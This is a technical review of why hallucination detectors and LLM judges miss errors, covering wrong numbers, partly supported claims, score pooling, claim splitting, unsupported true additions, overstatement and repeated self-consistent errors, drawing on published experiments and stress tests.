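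Cheng and colleagues suggest that models get numbers wrong because they split uncommon ones into pieces. A model might store 1000000 as a single token but split 7705453 into three. They cite earlier work in which models that split numbers this way were worse at finding the largest number in a text, but they did not test whether splitting caused the errors in the biographies. The explanation doesn't fit their own examples well, since 1977 and 41 are short and common. It also concerns how a model writes a number, and a detector could miss the error for a different reason. Both models are long out of date, so the counts are mainly of historical interest.

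### Correct numbers that detectors reject

Detectors also reject correct numbers that look different from those in the source. In the boiling-point example from Rao and Callison-Burch, the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck rejected 100°C, although the source gave the same temperature as 212°F. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that it did so because "100°C" does not appear in the document. This explanation is plausible, but one verdict isn't enough to confirm it.

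Claims that require addition cause similar errors. Kruengkrai, Yamagishi and Wang (2021), in *A Multi-Level Attention Model for Evidence-Based Fact Checking*, examined 100 errors shared by two versions of their fact-checking model. One involved the claim that the film *Philomena* had received seven award nominations. The evidence listed four BAFTA and three Golden Globe nominations, but both versions labeled the claim "refuted". Kruengkrai and colleagues attribute this error to the models' inability to add four and three. However, the evidence sentence says the film was "also" nominated for these awards, which implies that it had other nominations. Seven would then be a partial count, which makes the human label "supported" debatable.

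Li and Liu's rules failed in a simpler way. Six of their seven false alarms for overt errors were amounts that the original, untrained model had copied faithfully from the source but written in a form such as "$X million", which the rules did not match to the source amounts.

Given these false alarms, a high catch rate for wrong numbers may not mean that a detector can calculate. A detector that rejected every figure absent from the source would catch most changed values and most wrong totals. It would also reject every correct conversion and sum, and it would still accept "100 passengers and 5 crew", since both figures are in the source. It would score well on a test made only of changed values. A test of whether a detector can calculate needs correct computed figures as well as wrong ones.

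### Wrong counts in image captions

When the source is an image, there may be no written figure to match, so the detector has to count. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025), in *HalDec-Bench*, collected about 104,000 caption sentences written by a range of models. Human annotators judged about 16,800 of them incorrect and recorded the type of error, including wrong numbers. Detectors scored the sentences one at a time, from 0 to 100, on how well each matched its image.

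Saito and colleagues report that even advanced models are weak at detecting wrong counts, which they say confirms earlier findings. A likely reason is that the detector miscounts the objects. If it makes the same mistake as the captioning model, it will accept the error. High word overlap can't be the reason, because the detector compares the sentence with a picture.

Their results for all error types together are consistent with such shared mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro was the best detector on average, with an AUROC of 79.8 (guessing gives 50), but it scored only 54.2 on captions it had written itself. Those captions were hard for other detectors too, and GPT-5 reached only 60.4 on them. Gemini 3 Pro's low score therefore reflects the difficulty of the captions as well as any tendency to repeat its own mistakes.

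## Claims that mix true and false parts

A wrong number, wrong name, wrong date or added detail is often the only error in a sentence that otherwise agrees with the source. A claim has partial support when the source supports some of its sub-claims but not all of them. A detector that gives such a claim a single verdict can easily accept the whole claim because parts of it are true.

### WiCE's three labels

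In *WICE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied partial support in Wikipedia sentences that cite web pages. They used GPT-3.5 to split each sentence into sub-claims, three on average. Annotators compared every sub-claim with the cited pages and labeled it supported, partially supported or not supported. A sentence was labeled supported if all its sub-claims were supported, not supported if none had any support, and partially supported otherwise.

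| | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |
| Sub-claims | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |

More than half of the Wikipedia sentences that Kamoi and colleagues kept mixed supported and unsupported material. Partial support is probably less common in Wikipedia as a whole, because they dropped sentences with one sub-claim or more than six, and those in which an entailment classifier had accepted every sub-claim. They kept only 16% of the sentences they started with.

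Splitting claims into sub-claims did not isolate every error. Almost a fifth of the sub-claims were still only partially supported, and annotators marked just a quarter of the tokens in these as unsupported.

A detector could return "partially supported" as its verdict, but early classifiers did poorly on a similar label. For *QUANTEMP*, V, Anand and colleagues (2024) collected 15,514 claims about quantities and dates that professional fact-checkers had judged. They sorted the verdicts into "true", "false" and "conflicting" (partly incorrect). A classifier trained on these claims had an F1 of 71 (out of 100) for false claims and only 35 for conflicting ones. The scores rose to 80 and 40 when a language model first turned each claim into several questions and software looked up evidence for each one. The best classifier reached 47 on conflicting claims. These models were small by today's standards,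 so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The boundary between "conflicting" and "false" is also unclear. One claim was that US families earning $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794 under a Republican plan. According to the evidence, 8 million households with incomes up to about that level would face such an increase, but only 6.5% of households in the bottom three fifths by income would pay more at all. Fact-checkers rated the claim "false", while the classifier that worked without questions labeled it "conflicting", which seems defensible because the amount was right.

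### How pooling can hide a false part

Most test sets and detectors allow only two verdicts, so they need a rule for mixed claims. Usually, one unsupported part makes the whole claim unsupported, because people who rely on a claim rely on all of it. For example, a wrong dose can be dangerous even if the drug name is correct.

Kamoi and colleagues applied this rule when they tested entailment classifiers, merging "partially supported" with "not supported". The merged class held 67% of the sentences, and about four fifths of those had some support. Recall on this test therefore depends mostly on how a classifier handles mixed sentences. The best classifier, trained partly on WiCE, labeled 79% of whole sentences and 85% of sub-claims correctly. In a sample of 50 sentences, human readers labeled 92% of whole sentences and 94% of sub-claims correctly.

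Some of the difficulty may arise because the classifiers scored each sentence against one passage at a time and kept the highest score. A true sentence can fail this test if one passage supports its first half and another supports its second half.

A detector that scores each part separately has to combine the scores into one verdict, and some ways of combining them break the strict rule. For example, a claim might have five sub-claims, four scoring 0.95 and one scoring 0.10, with a threshold of 0.5.

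| Pooling method | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (4 × 0.95 + 0.10) / 5 | 0.78 | Accept |
| Geometric mean | (0.95⁴ × 0.10)^(1/5) | 0.61 | Accept |
| Harmonic mean | 5 / (4/0.95 + 1/0.10) | 0.35 | Reject |
| Minimum | lowest of the five | 0.10 | Reject |

With the mean, the claim passes whatever the fifth part scores, because the four true parts keep the mean at 0.76 or higher. The geometric and harmonic means give more weight to low scores, but this effect weakens as claims get longer, so only the minimum follows the strict rule at any length. For example, if nine parts score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the harmonic mean is 0.51 and the claim passes.

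The choice matters because long answers have many parts. Magomere and colleagues used the strict rule for sentences, but for whole answers they followed earlier work and took the harmonic mean, with a threshold of 0.5. One of their test sets, BingChat, consists of long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, which their system split into about 31 sub-claims each. If 30 of these scored 0.95, the last one would have to score below about 0.03 for the answer to fail. Tang and colleagues observed that detectors often return such extreme scores, so this method can still catch a single error, but only if the detector is almost certain of it.

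An entailment classifier that scores a whole claim at once doesn't calculate any of these averages, but its design doesn't make it behave like the minimum either.

### The free-trial answer, split and checked

The strict rule is easy to apply when a detector splits an answer into sub-claims before checking it. The free-trial answer shows how this works in Yu and colleagues' pipeline, which checks sub-claims against windows of the source and then against the whole source.

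The answer has five sub-claims, which keep any negations, quantities, dates and hedges from the original wording. The judge compares each sub-claim with each window and labels it as supported, contradicted or not found. A sub-claim counts as contradicted if any window contradicts it, and as supported if at least one window supports it and none contradicts it.

When the judge then reads the whole source, its prompt mentions any window that supported or contradicted the sub-claim, but the judge must find the evidence again. The whole answer fails if any sub-claim's final label is "contradicted" or "not found".

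The policy has four sentences. With windows of two sentences, the labels are as follows.

| Sub-claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Whole source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Not found | Supported | Supported | Supported |
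| Verified new users can get one extra week | Not found | Not found | Not found | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The extra week is supported only in the last column, because its evidence is in sentences 1, 2 and 4. The experiments used much larger windows of 25 sentences, with an overlap of ten.

Splitting explains little of the pipeline's lead over Vectara's whole-answer scorer on RAGTruth++. The pipeline's recall was 71.8% and the scorer's was 26.9%, but GPT-4o mini, the pipeline's judge, reached 63.0% with a single direct prompt. The change of model and prompt therefore accounts for about 36 of the 45 percentage points, and the pipeline adds the other nine.

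Most of those nine points seem to come from rereading the whole source. Without that step, the pipeline caught 65.5%, only 2.5 points more than the direct prompt. That difference could be noise, since the pipeline's F1 had a standard deviation of 1.4 points over three runs.

Yu and colleagues nonetheless call splitting and local checking the main source of improvement, and they are right about locating errors. They compared the text each method marked with the text annotators marked, character by character. The pipeline's F1 was 40.4%, compared with 8.1% for the direct prompt. On their larger test set, the pipeline also identified 41% of the answers that contradicted the source, compared with 28% for a direct prompt.

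The same measurements show misses that answer-level recall does not count. The pipeline caught 72% of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth++, but its marks covered only 34% of the hallucinated text. An answer counts as caught if the judge rejects any part of it, even a true part rejected by mistake, and many of these answers contain several errors. An engineer who looks for misses only among accepted answers will therefore overlook false sub-claims in the rejected ones.

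### When the false part stays attached

Splitting a claim helps only if it separates the false part from the true ones. In their error analysis, Magomere and colleagues noticed that when their system left a compound claim whole, it tended to accept the claim on evidence for only part of it. Their analysis offers little evidence for a general pattern, because they give no counts and their one example, the claim about Howard Taylor and the Royal College of Surgeons, has a debatable label.

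Their results on the BingChat answers are stronger evidence. They compared their system with DyDecomp, an earlier system that learns when to split claims but rarely splits them.

| | DyDecomp | Magomere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-claims per answer | 1.7 | 30.7 |
| Unsupported answers caught | 8% | 50% |
| Supported answers accepted | 94% | 61% |
| Balanced accuracy | 51% | 56% |

Magomere and colleagues explain that unsupported answers usually mix true and false statements. A web search based on an almost unsplit answer is unlikely to find evidence against one detail in it, while a search based on a single sub-claim has a better chance. The explanation is sensible, but DyDecomp kept its original models, including a different checking model, so splitting may not account for the whole difference.

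Finer splitting also did little for overall reliability. Both systems had a balanced accuracy close to 50%, which is what guessing would give. Finer splitting mainly replaced misses with false alarms. The published F1 scores put DyDecomp ahead, by 67.6 to 59.2. These scores can't be averages over both classes, although the paper labels them that way, because a system that catches 8% of unsupported answers could not average that much. They are consistent with F1 for supported answers alone, and a program that accepted every answer would beat both systems on that measure.

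Training can lead a splitter to divide claims less. Magomere and colleagues tried rewarding their splitter only for how well the final verdicts matched the labels. On biographies, the subject of its training data, it went from 2.0 sub-claims per sentence to 1.5, and F1 rose by five points. On general-knowledge questions it also produced fewer sub-claims, but F1 fell by almost four points. The final version added training on examples from a larger model and a separate reward for clear, complete sub-claims.

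A splitter can also omit part of a sentence. When Kamoi and colleagues had workers check the splits of 700 Wikipedia sentences, about 8% of the splits were missing some of the information. If the missing part is the false one, every remaining sub-claim can be true, and the sentence will then pass. GPT-3.5 made those splits, and current models probably omit less, but a detector that checks only the sub-claims cannot detect an omission.

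### When false alarms add up

Under the strict rule, each extra sub-claim is another chance to reject a sound answer. Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 2% of true sub-claims and its errors are independent. The chance that it rejects a sound answer with n sub-claims is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 18% for ten sub-claims and 47% for 31. To keep the rate at 5% for ten sub-claims, the detector could wrongly reject only about 0.5% of true ones. Real errors tend to cluster, since one confusing passage can affect several sub-claims, so the actual rate for whole answers would be somewhat lower than the formula gives.

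Pointless sub-claims add to the risk that a correct sentence fails the check. In the Harrison Ford example from Magomere and colleagues, a correct sentence failed after FActScore split it into sub-claims that included "1942 is a year" and "July is a month", which a biography has no reason to state.

Yu and colleagues found a milder version of the same trade-off when they compared splitting an answer sentence by sentence with splitting it all at once. On summaries, splitting sentence by sentence raised recall from 77% to 83% but lowered precision from 72% to 67%. They saw the same pattern in answers to questions and in descriptions written from data.

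Splitting short claims may not be worth the false alarms it causes. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) describe a system that divides a claim into core statements and qualifiers, such as a time or a condition, and checks them separately. They compared this with having the same model check the whole claim directly, using ClearFacts, the set of claims whose labels Seo and colleagues had cleaned. Direct checking had a higher F1 with all five models, by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

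The gap was widest for Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba. It caught about 96% of the unsupported claims with or without splitting, so splitting had little room to help. But it accepted 81% of the supported claims when it checked them directly and only 73% when it split them with TriQua.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues read 50 claims that TriQua had rejected even though they were labeled as supported and had passed the direct check.

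| Reason for the disagreement | Claims |
|---|---|
| The claim itself was flawed, for example by overstating the source | 23 |
| TriQua was too strict about a reasonable paraphrase or inference | 20 |
| TriQua split the claim wrongly | 4 |
| The source or claim had a typo or inconsistency | 2 |
| The text was an instruction, which is neither true nor false | 1 |

Splitting errors were rare. The largest group contains claims with problems such as the wrong scope or an unsupported modifier, which the direct check had accepted. TriQua was arguably right to reject these claims. If so, nearly half of the apparent false alarms were correct rejections, and the direct check had missed a false part in each of those claims but was not penalized for it. With only 50 claims, the 95% interval for the share of correct rejections is 33% to 60%.

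The true gap between the two methods is therefore probably smaller than the published one. How much smaller is unclear, because the 50 claims include none that the direct check rejected and TriQua accepted. The result also suggests that labels are least reliable for partly supported claims. An annotator who reads a claim as a whole can overlook a small unsupported modifier for the same reason a detector can. Such misses may remain even in a test set that researchers have cleaned.

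Peisakhovsky and colleagues compared splitting with direct checking on the harder task of finding each separate error in a summary. In direct checking, a model reasoned freely about the summary and then listed the errors it found. In splitting, it divided the summary into facts, checked each fact, described any errors and merged the duplicates. Direct checking had the higher average F1, 0.60 against 0.55.

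| Model | F1 with free reasoning | F1 with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Most of the difference comes from Gemini, whose recall fell from 0.54 to 0.30 when it had to split. Without Gemini, the averages are 0.61 and 0.59, so these results are weak evidence against splitting in general.

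More surprisingly, splitting lowered average recall from 0.57 to 0.48 and slightly raised precision. One possible reason is that a single fact can contain several errors. In an example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, the police investigate the company Philips and let it continue operating, but the summary says they ordered Amazon to stop operating. A model that checks this fact may report the wrong order and overlook the wrong company. That omission wouldn't matter under the strict rule, which needs only one error to reject a summary, but FINAL counts every error. This explanation is a guess, since the model was prompted to report each error separately.

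### True parts, wrongly joined

Sometimes every part of a claim is true but the combination is false. Suppose a search returns pages about two people named Maria Silva, one a chemist and the other a novelist who won a prize in 2019. A language model merges them and writes that the chemist Maria Silva won a prize in 2019. A splitter turns this into "Maria Silva is a chemist" and "Maria Silva won a prize in 2019". Each page supports one sub-claim, so both score highly and so does their minimum. The strict rule doesn't catch the error because splitting removed the false link between the two facts. Some of the composition errors in FINAL have a similar structure.

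The order of events can mislead in the same way. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent, Amy and Mike break up, and Amy later goes out with John. A retelling that puts the outing with John first makes the outing seem to have provoked the violence. Each event did happen, so a detector that checks them one at a time will accept them all.

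The MontageLie test set measures this weakness. It was built from 1,303 television transcripts and literary texts, each with a summary. GPT-4o mini listed the events in a summary, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new text one event at a time, presenting each as the next thing to happen. In the easiest version, 80% to 90% of event pairs were in the wrong order, and in the hardest only 5% to 15% were. Human readers checked 200 of the false texts and found that nearly all had changed the story's meaning while keeping its events.

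FActScore, which splits a text into facts smaller than sentences, had an AUROC of 50.5 with GPT-4o mini as its judge, no better than guessing. The same model scored 64.2 when it judged the whole text without splitting. This was the best result of any detector tested but still poor, and it fell from 68.8 on the easiest texts to 58.6 on the hardest. Methods that split a text into sentences scored between 52 and 57.

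Even these modest scores may slightly overstate the detectors' ability. A simple measure that counts the words a text shares with the source, regardless of order, scored 54. The true and false texts must therefore differ a little in wording as well as in the order of events, and a detector could use that difference without tracking the events.

Careful splitting preserves some of the links between facts. Magomere and colleagues warn their annotators against splitting "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists", and their splitter has to identify relations such as cause and time before it writes sub-claims. Liu and colleagues use qualifiers for the same purpose, for example to keep the date and the exclusion of overseas departments attached to a figure for France's population. Both methods can keep a link that a sentence states outright, but in MontageLie the false link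 often comes only from the order of the sentences, so no sub-claim contains it.

Zheng and colleagues therefore propose DoveScore, a detector that separates events from descriptions and checks both the truth of each part and the order of the events. It outperformed the other splitting methods by over 8% and scored close to GPT-4o mini reading the whole text.

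## Plausible statements that the source does not support

A claim can be entirely true even if the source does not support it. True details that the source does not mention, such as the name "Ryugu" for the asteroid in the Hayabusa2 example, were the most common type of miss for all four models that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested. Detectors also miss claims that go further than the source, such as a possibility restated as a fact.

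### Replacing true details with false ones

To find out whether models accept true additions because they already know the facts, Peisakhovsky and colleagues ran a two-step test, using only GPT-4o.

The team first checked whether GPT-4o's knowledge included the added facts. For each addition, annotators read the source and wrote a question that the added detail would answer. If a summary added that Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon on July 20, 1969, the question was when he did so. GPT-4o then judged whether the proposed answer was correct by replying "A" or "B". The team estimated P(True), the probability that it would choose "correct". They averaged ten runs with the options in one order and ten with the order reversed, in case GPT-4o was biased toward one letter. For the true additions, the probabilities clustered near 1, so GPT-4o's knowledge included most of these facts.

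Annotators then replaced the true details with similar but false ones to test whether this knowledge caused the misses. For example, if a summary correctly placed protests in London but the source gave no location, they might substitute another British city. GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the altered errors.

The source supports neither version of such a claim, so a detector that relied only on the source would have equal reason to reject both. Only outside knowledge can show that "London" is right and the other city is wrong. The result therefore suggests that GPT-4o often judged the added details by what it had learned in training.

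Peisakhovsky and colleagues don't report running GPT-4o again on the unchanged summaries. This control is important because GPT-4o's output varies between runs, so it would probably have caught some of the original errors on a second try. With its best prompt, it found 51% of all the errors in FINAL. That is a rough upper limit for the second try, since GPT-4o should do worse on errors it has already missed once. If that limit holds, making the details false raised the catch rate by at least 37 percentage points.

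Some of the altered details may also have conflicted with the source. If an article about the protests mentioned the Metropolitan Police, a detector could rule out Leeds. The paper doesn't give the number of altered claims, but 88.1% would fit 89 out of 101. That result would have a 95% interval from 80% to 93%. The effect is probably real and large, but its exact size is unknown.

### When the source conflicts with memory

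An older experiment kept the claim the same and changed the source. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) started with pairs of sentences such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They then replaced the first sentence's verb phrase at random, so it might become "George Bush resided in Texas". The second sentence is still true, but the first no longer supports it.

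They also asked each model whether the second sentence was true, without showing the first. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were all about twice as likely to wrongly accept a sentence as supported if they had called it true. In a manual check, about 10% of the random replacements happened to support the second sentence, probably too few to explain the doubling.

Some newer models follow the source much better when it openly contradicts what they have learned. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 LLM judges grade answers against a reference answer, then swapped the reference for a wrong one. The table shows the judges' accuracy on science questions when the wrong reference was a random answer of the same kind.

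| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |

The drop nearly vanished when the new reference was the judge's own wrong answer to the question, so the judges could apply a wrong reference if it agreed with what they had learned. Prompting did not reliably fix the problem for GPT-4o. A firmer instruction to follow the reference cut its loss on these questions from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.

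Lee and colleagues argue that more capable judges are no safer. Their results for open models of different sizes support this, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in the main tests. The judges' accuracy fell most on answers that matched the swapped reference. They often rejected these answers, which for a detector would be false alarms. The experiment shows that memory can override a source, but it is weaker evidence about misses.

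### When the source is silent

GPT-5 had more trouble when the source merely lacked a fact. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labeled 2,044 sentences from summaries, with a separate class, "Out-Dependent", for sentences that follow from the source only when combined with knowledge of the world. In one example, the source describes the golfer Jack Nicklaus collecting a sixth green jacket, and the summary credits him with six Masters titles. The two match only for a reader who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket.

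About 9% of the sentences were Out-Dependent. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5 and four other language models the definition of this class, but all five found few of these sentences and labeled most of the ones they missed as faithful. Giving GPT-5 the web pages that the annotators had consulted improved the precision of its "Out-Dependent" labels but did not help it find more of the sentences. GPT-5 seems to have missed them because it used outside knowledge without separating it from what was in the source, rather than because it lacked knowledge.

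People also accept plausible statements that the source does not support. One source in *FaithBench* mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. All the original annotators accepted the summary, although working out the year takes outside knowledge.

### Should a true addition count as an error?

Whether true additions count as errors affects which misses an engineer will try to fix. If they are acceptable, 102 of GPT-4o's 150 misses in FINAL are no longer errors, and almost two thirds of the remaining 48 misrepresent something in the source. The choice can also change how reliable a model appears. Ding and colleagues labeled 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries unfaithful and another 16% Out-Dependent or ambiguous. GPT-5's error rate is therefore 6% under a lenient rule and up to 22% under a strict one.

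The strict rule makes sense when the source is the authority, as with a company's policy or a patient's record. Yu and colleagues adopt it so that an auditor can verify every claim by reading only the retrieved documents, and they accept that the detector will flag correct statements whenever those documents are incomplete. In these settings, a detector that accepts claims from memory is dangerous even if most of them are true, because it may also accept last year's price or a common misconception.

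Many readers of a news summary would be glad to learn that the asteroid was Ryugu. *FaithBench* has a "benign" label for additions that a reader would accept or welcome, but Ding and colleagues found the label too subjective to apply consistently. They required their own annotators to cite a reliable web page for every sentence labeled Out-Dependent. This takes longer, but annotators don't have to judge readers' tastes, and someone else can check their decisions.

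When a user asks a general question and the documents are only an aid, a looser rule may be better. A judge prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) marks an answer unfaithful only if it contradicts the context or if the task, such as summarization, requires the answer to come from the context. Otherwise the model may use its own knowledge, even if no one can verify it. This rule avoids penalizing helpful additions, but it would also let an answer name the asteroid as Bennu, so the detector needs a separate check for truth.

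*HalluHard* (2026) argues that tests of support partly measure whether a model can obey an instruction to use only the given text. On this view, a model that adds the true detail "Ryugu" has disobeyed an instruction, while one that adds the false detail "Bennu" has made something up. The distinction is useful because the two faults may need different fixes. It is also a good reason to label true additions separately in a test set, so that a bank could count them as errors and a news site could ignore them without anyone annotating the answers twice.

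### Claims that are stronger than the source

Overstatement is harder to excuse because it leaves the reader more confident than the evidence justifies. Suppose a source reports that a drug may reduce pain in some adults, and a summary states that the drug reduces pain in adults. Nearly all the words match, and the two sentences would score as very similar. But similarity is the same in both directions, so the score can't show that the stronger sentence supports the weaker one while the weaker doesn't support the stronger. McKenna and colleagues give the example that "Geysers are common to New Zealand" supports "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but not the reverse.

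Language models often overstate what a source says. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases, even though the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalization were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) similarly found that models tended to make statements more certain when rewriting them. It notes that earlier studies of rewriting mostly checked whether the facts were preserved and paid little attention to certainty.

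Annotators often overlook overstatement. Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 unsupported spans they had added to RAGTruth into four patterns and a remainder.

| Pattern | Spans | Share | In the source | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 1,367 | 38.6% | Turkey is the easiest place from which to enter Syria | Turkey is "a common route to Syria" |
| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 900 | 25.4% | 95 passengers and 5 crew | 100 passengers and 5 crew |
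| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.5% | To sue for defamation, a fraternity would have to establish damages | The fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm" |
| Prior knowledge interference | 286 | 8.1% | The plaintiff is "Joe Doe" | The plaintiff is "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 | 10.3% | | |

Generalizations and inferences stated as fact make up 56% of the added spans. Detectors may miss a different mix of errors than RAGTruth's original annotators did, because fatigue can make a human reader overlook a small exaggeration but doesn't affect software.

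The small share for prior knowledge is also consistent with the results from FINAL. The two categories cover different errors, since "John Doe" replaces a name in the source and "Ryugu" adds one. The language model that chose answers for review may also have missed many true additions, if it had the same weakness as GPT-4o.

There is less evidence on how often detectors miss overstatement. Yu and colleagues report that the tagger LettuceDetect marked nothing in the answer about Turkey. They also acknowledge that their own pipeline can treat a hedged statement and a stronger version as equivalent when the topic is the same, even though its splitting step is designed to keep hedges. They don't give recall for each pattern, so the miss rate for overstatement is unknown.

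One possible remedy is a separate check for certainty. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes a program that looks for rewrites that state hearsay as fact. A language model reads one sentence at a time, labels whether it is hedged and whether it is attributed to someone, and copies out the words that led to each label. The rest of the program, not the model, compares the rewrite with the original.

On real-world text, the program had a recall of 95% and a precision of 73%. It did worse on the summaries in FRANK, where an early version flagged 65% of the correct sentences, partly because it read cues from neighboring sentences, so a "not" in one sentence could appear to negate the next. After its developers fixed this and another fault, the program still flagged 37.5% of the correct sentences. That is too many for most uses, although the program might work as a first filter before a person reads the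 text.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

Plausible false statements are especially hard to catch without a source, because detectors such as SelfCheckGPT miss any mistake that a model keeps repeating. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes by comparing a model's most likely answer to a question with 15 more sampled answers. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it did.

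Semantic entropy, a popular consistency method, shows why these errors escape. It groups sampled answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers split evenly between two meanings, H is 0.69. If all ten agree, H is 0, whether they are right or wrong. A repeated mistake therefore looks exactly like a fact the model knows well.

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detector on four models' answers to trivia and science questions. For each model, they used two test sets with equal numbers of errors and the same number of correct answers. The errors in one set were all self-consistent, while those in the other varied. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset, calculated from the published scores. Guessing would score 0.50.

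| Detector | What it uses | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability | Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe | A small classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the team's decision to keep only errors that showed no variation. Some of the correct answers did vary, and so looked less certain. The results for the other three detectors are more informative, because those detectors don't measure agreement but still got worse. This suggests that a repeated error also resembles a correct answer in the model's probabilities and activations.

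Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they make up a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes. Rewording the question may not help either, since *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes errors that persist across different prompts and suggests checking them against outside sources.

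Reasoning before answering also makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that everything else about each model stayed the same. Each answered every problem eight times. For a problem with n wrong answers, of which n_a give the particular answer a, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random agree is

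C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If four of six wrong answers are identical and the other two are each different, C is 12/30, or 0.4. Reasoning raised the average of C in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. A reasoning model thus makes fewer mistakes, but a consistency check may catch a smaller fraction of them. Althoubi studied majority voting on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so this possible drop in detection still needs testing with hallucination detectors.

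Tan and colleagues propose bringing in a second model, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same one consistently. The second model reads the first model's answer, and a small classifier trained on its activations produces a score. The final score is

(1 − λ) × (score from the first model) + λ × (score from the second model),

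with λ chosen on validation data. This raised the probe's average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86.

Much of the improvement may come from using a better second model. On science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on that model's own activations scored 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination, so the first model added almost nothing. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, which gives the first model no weight. But a small model from another family also helped. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.813 alone, yet the combination reached 0.845, which suggests that the two models have partly different blind spots. The method needs access to both models' activations, so a developer who uses a commercial model could apply only the second model's probe.

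## Testing why a type of case is missed

A label such as "word-overlap error" is a guess about why a detector accepted a false claim. To test it, the analyst needs to change the input in a way that should alter the verdict if the guess is right and have a different effect if another explanation is right.

Much of the method comes from research on natural language inference, where the source is called the premise, the claim is called the hypothesis, and the possible verdicts are "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral".

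### Six stress tests from 2018

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, began by reading 100 errors that one of the best models of the time made on each of two test sets. One set had the same genres of text as the training data ("matched") and the other had different genres. On the matched set they attributed 29% of errors to word overlap, 13% to negation, 12% to missing knowledge of the world, 5% to antonyms and 4% to numerical reasoning. Long premises and bad grammar accounted for 3% each, and 6% of the examples were ambiguous even to people. They found no obvious cause for another 26%.

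They then wrote programs to generate new examples for six of the suspected causes, and tested six models on those examples. On ordinary examples from the matched set, the models were right 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

| Suspected cause | How the test changes the text | Accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Replaces a word in the source with its opposite, as in "I hate the Cinderella story" for "I love the Cinderella story" | 6–36% |
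| Numerical reasoning | Changes a number, or adds "more than" or "less than" | 21–31% |
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the claim | 47–58% |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the claim | 40–52% |
| Long source | Adds "and true is true" to the source five times | 48–64% |
| Spelling | Swaps or mistypes letters in one word of the claim | 51–68% |

The antonym and number tests are the most relevant to misses. Replacing a word with its antonym usually makes a claim false, and in 86% of their errors on the matched antonym test, the models accepted the changed claim. On the number test, two of the models wrongly accepted the claim in 78% of the errors they shared. The claims in both tests repeat almost all of the source's words, so these results fit the word-overlap explanation. They would also fit a model that can't recognize antonyms or compare numbers.

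The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to a claim, which lowers the proportion of the claim's words that also appear in the source. The test therefore shows whether low overlap leads a model to reject claims, which for a detector means false alarms. It is less helpful for explaining misses related to word overlap, because most of them involve claims that share too many words with the source.

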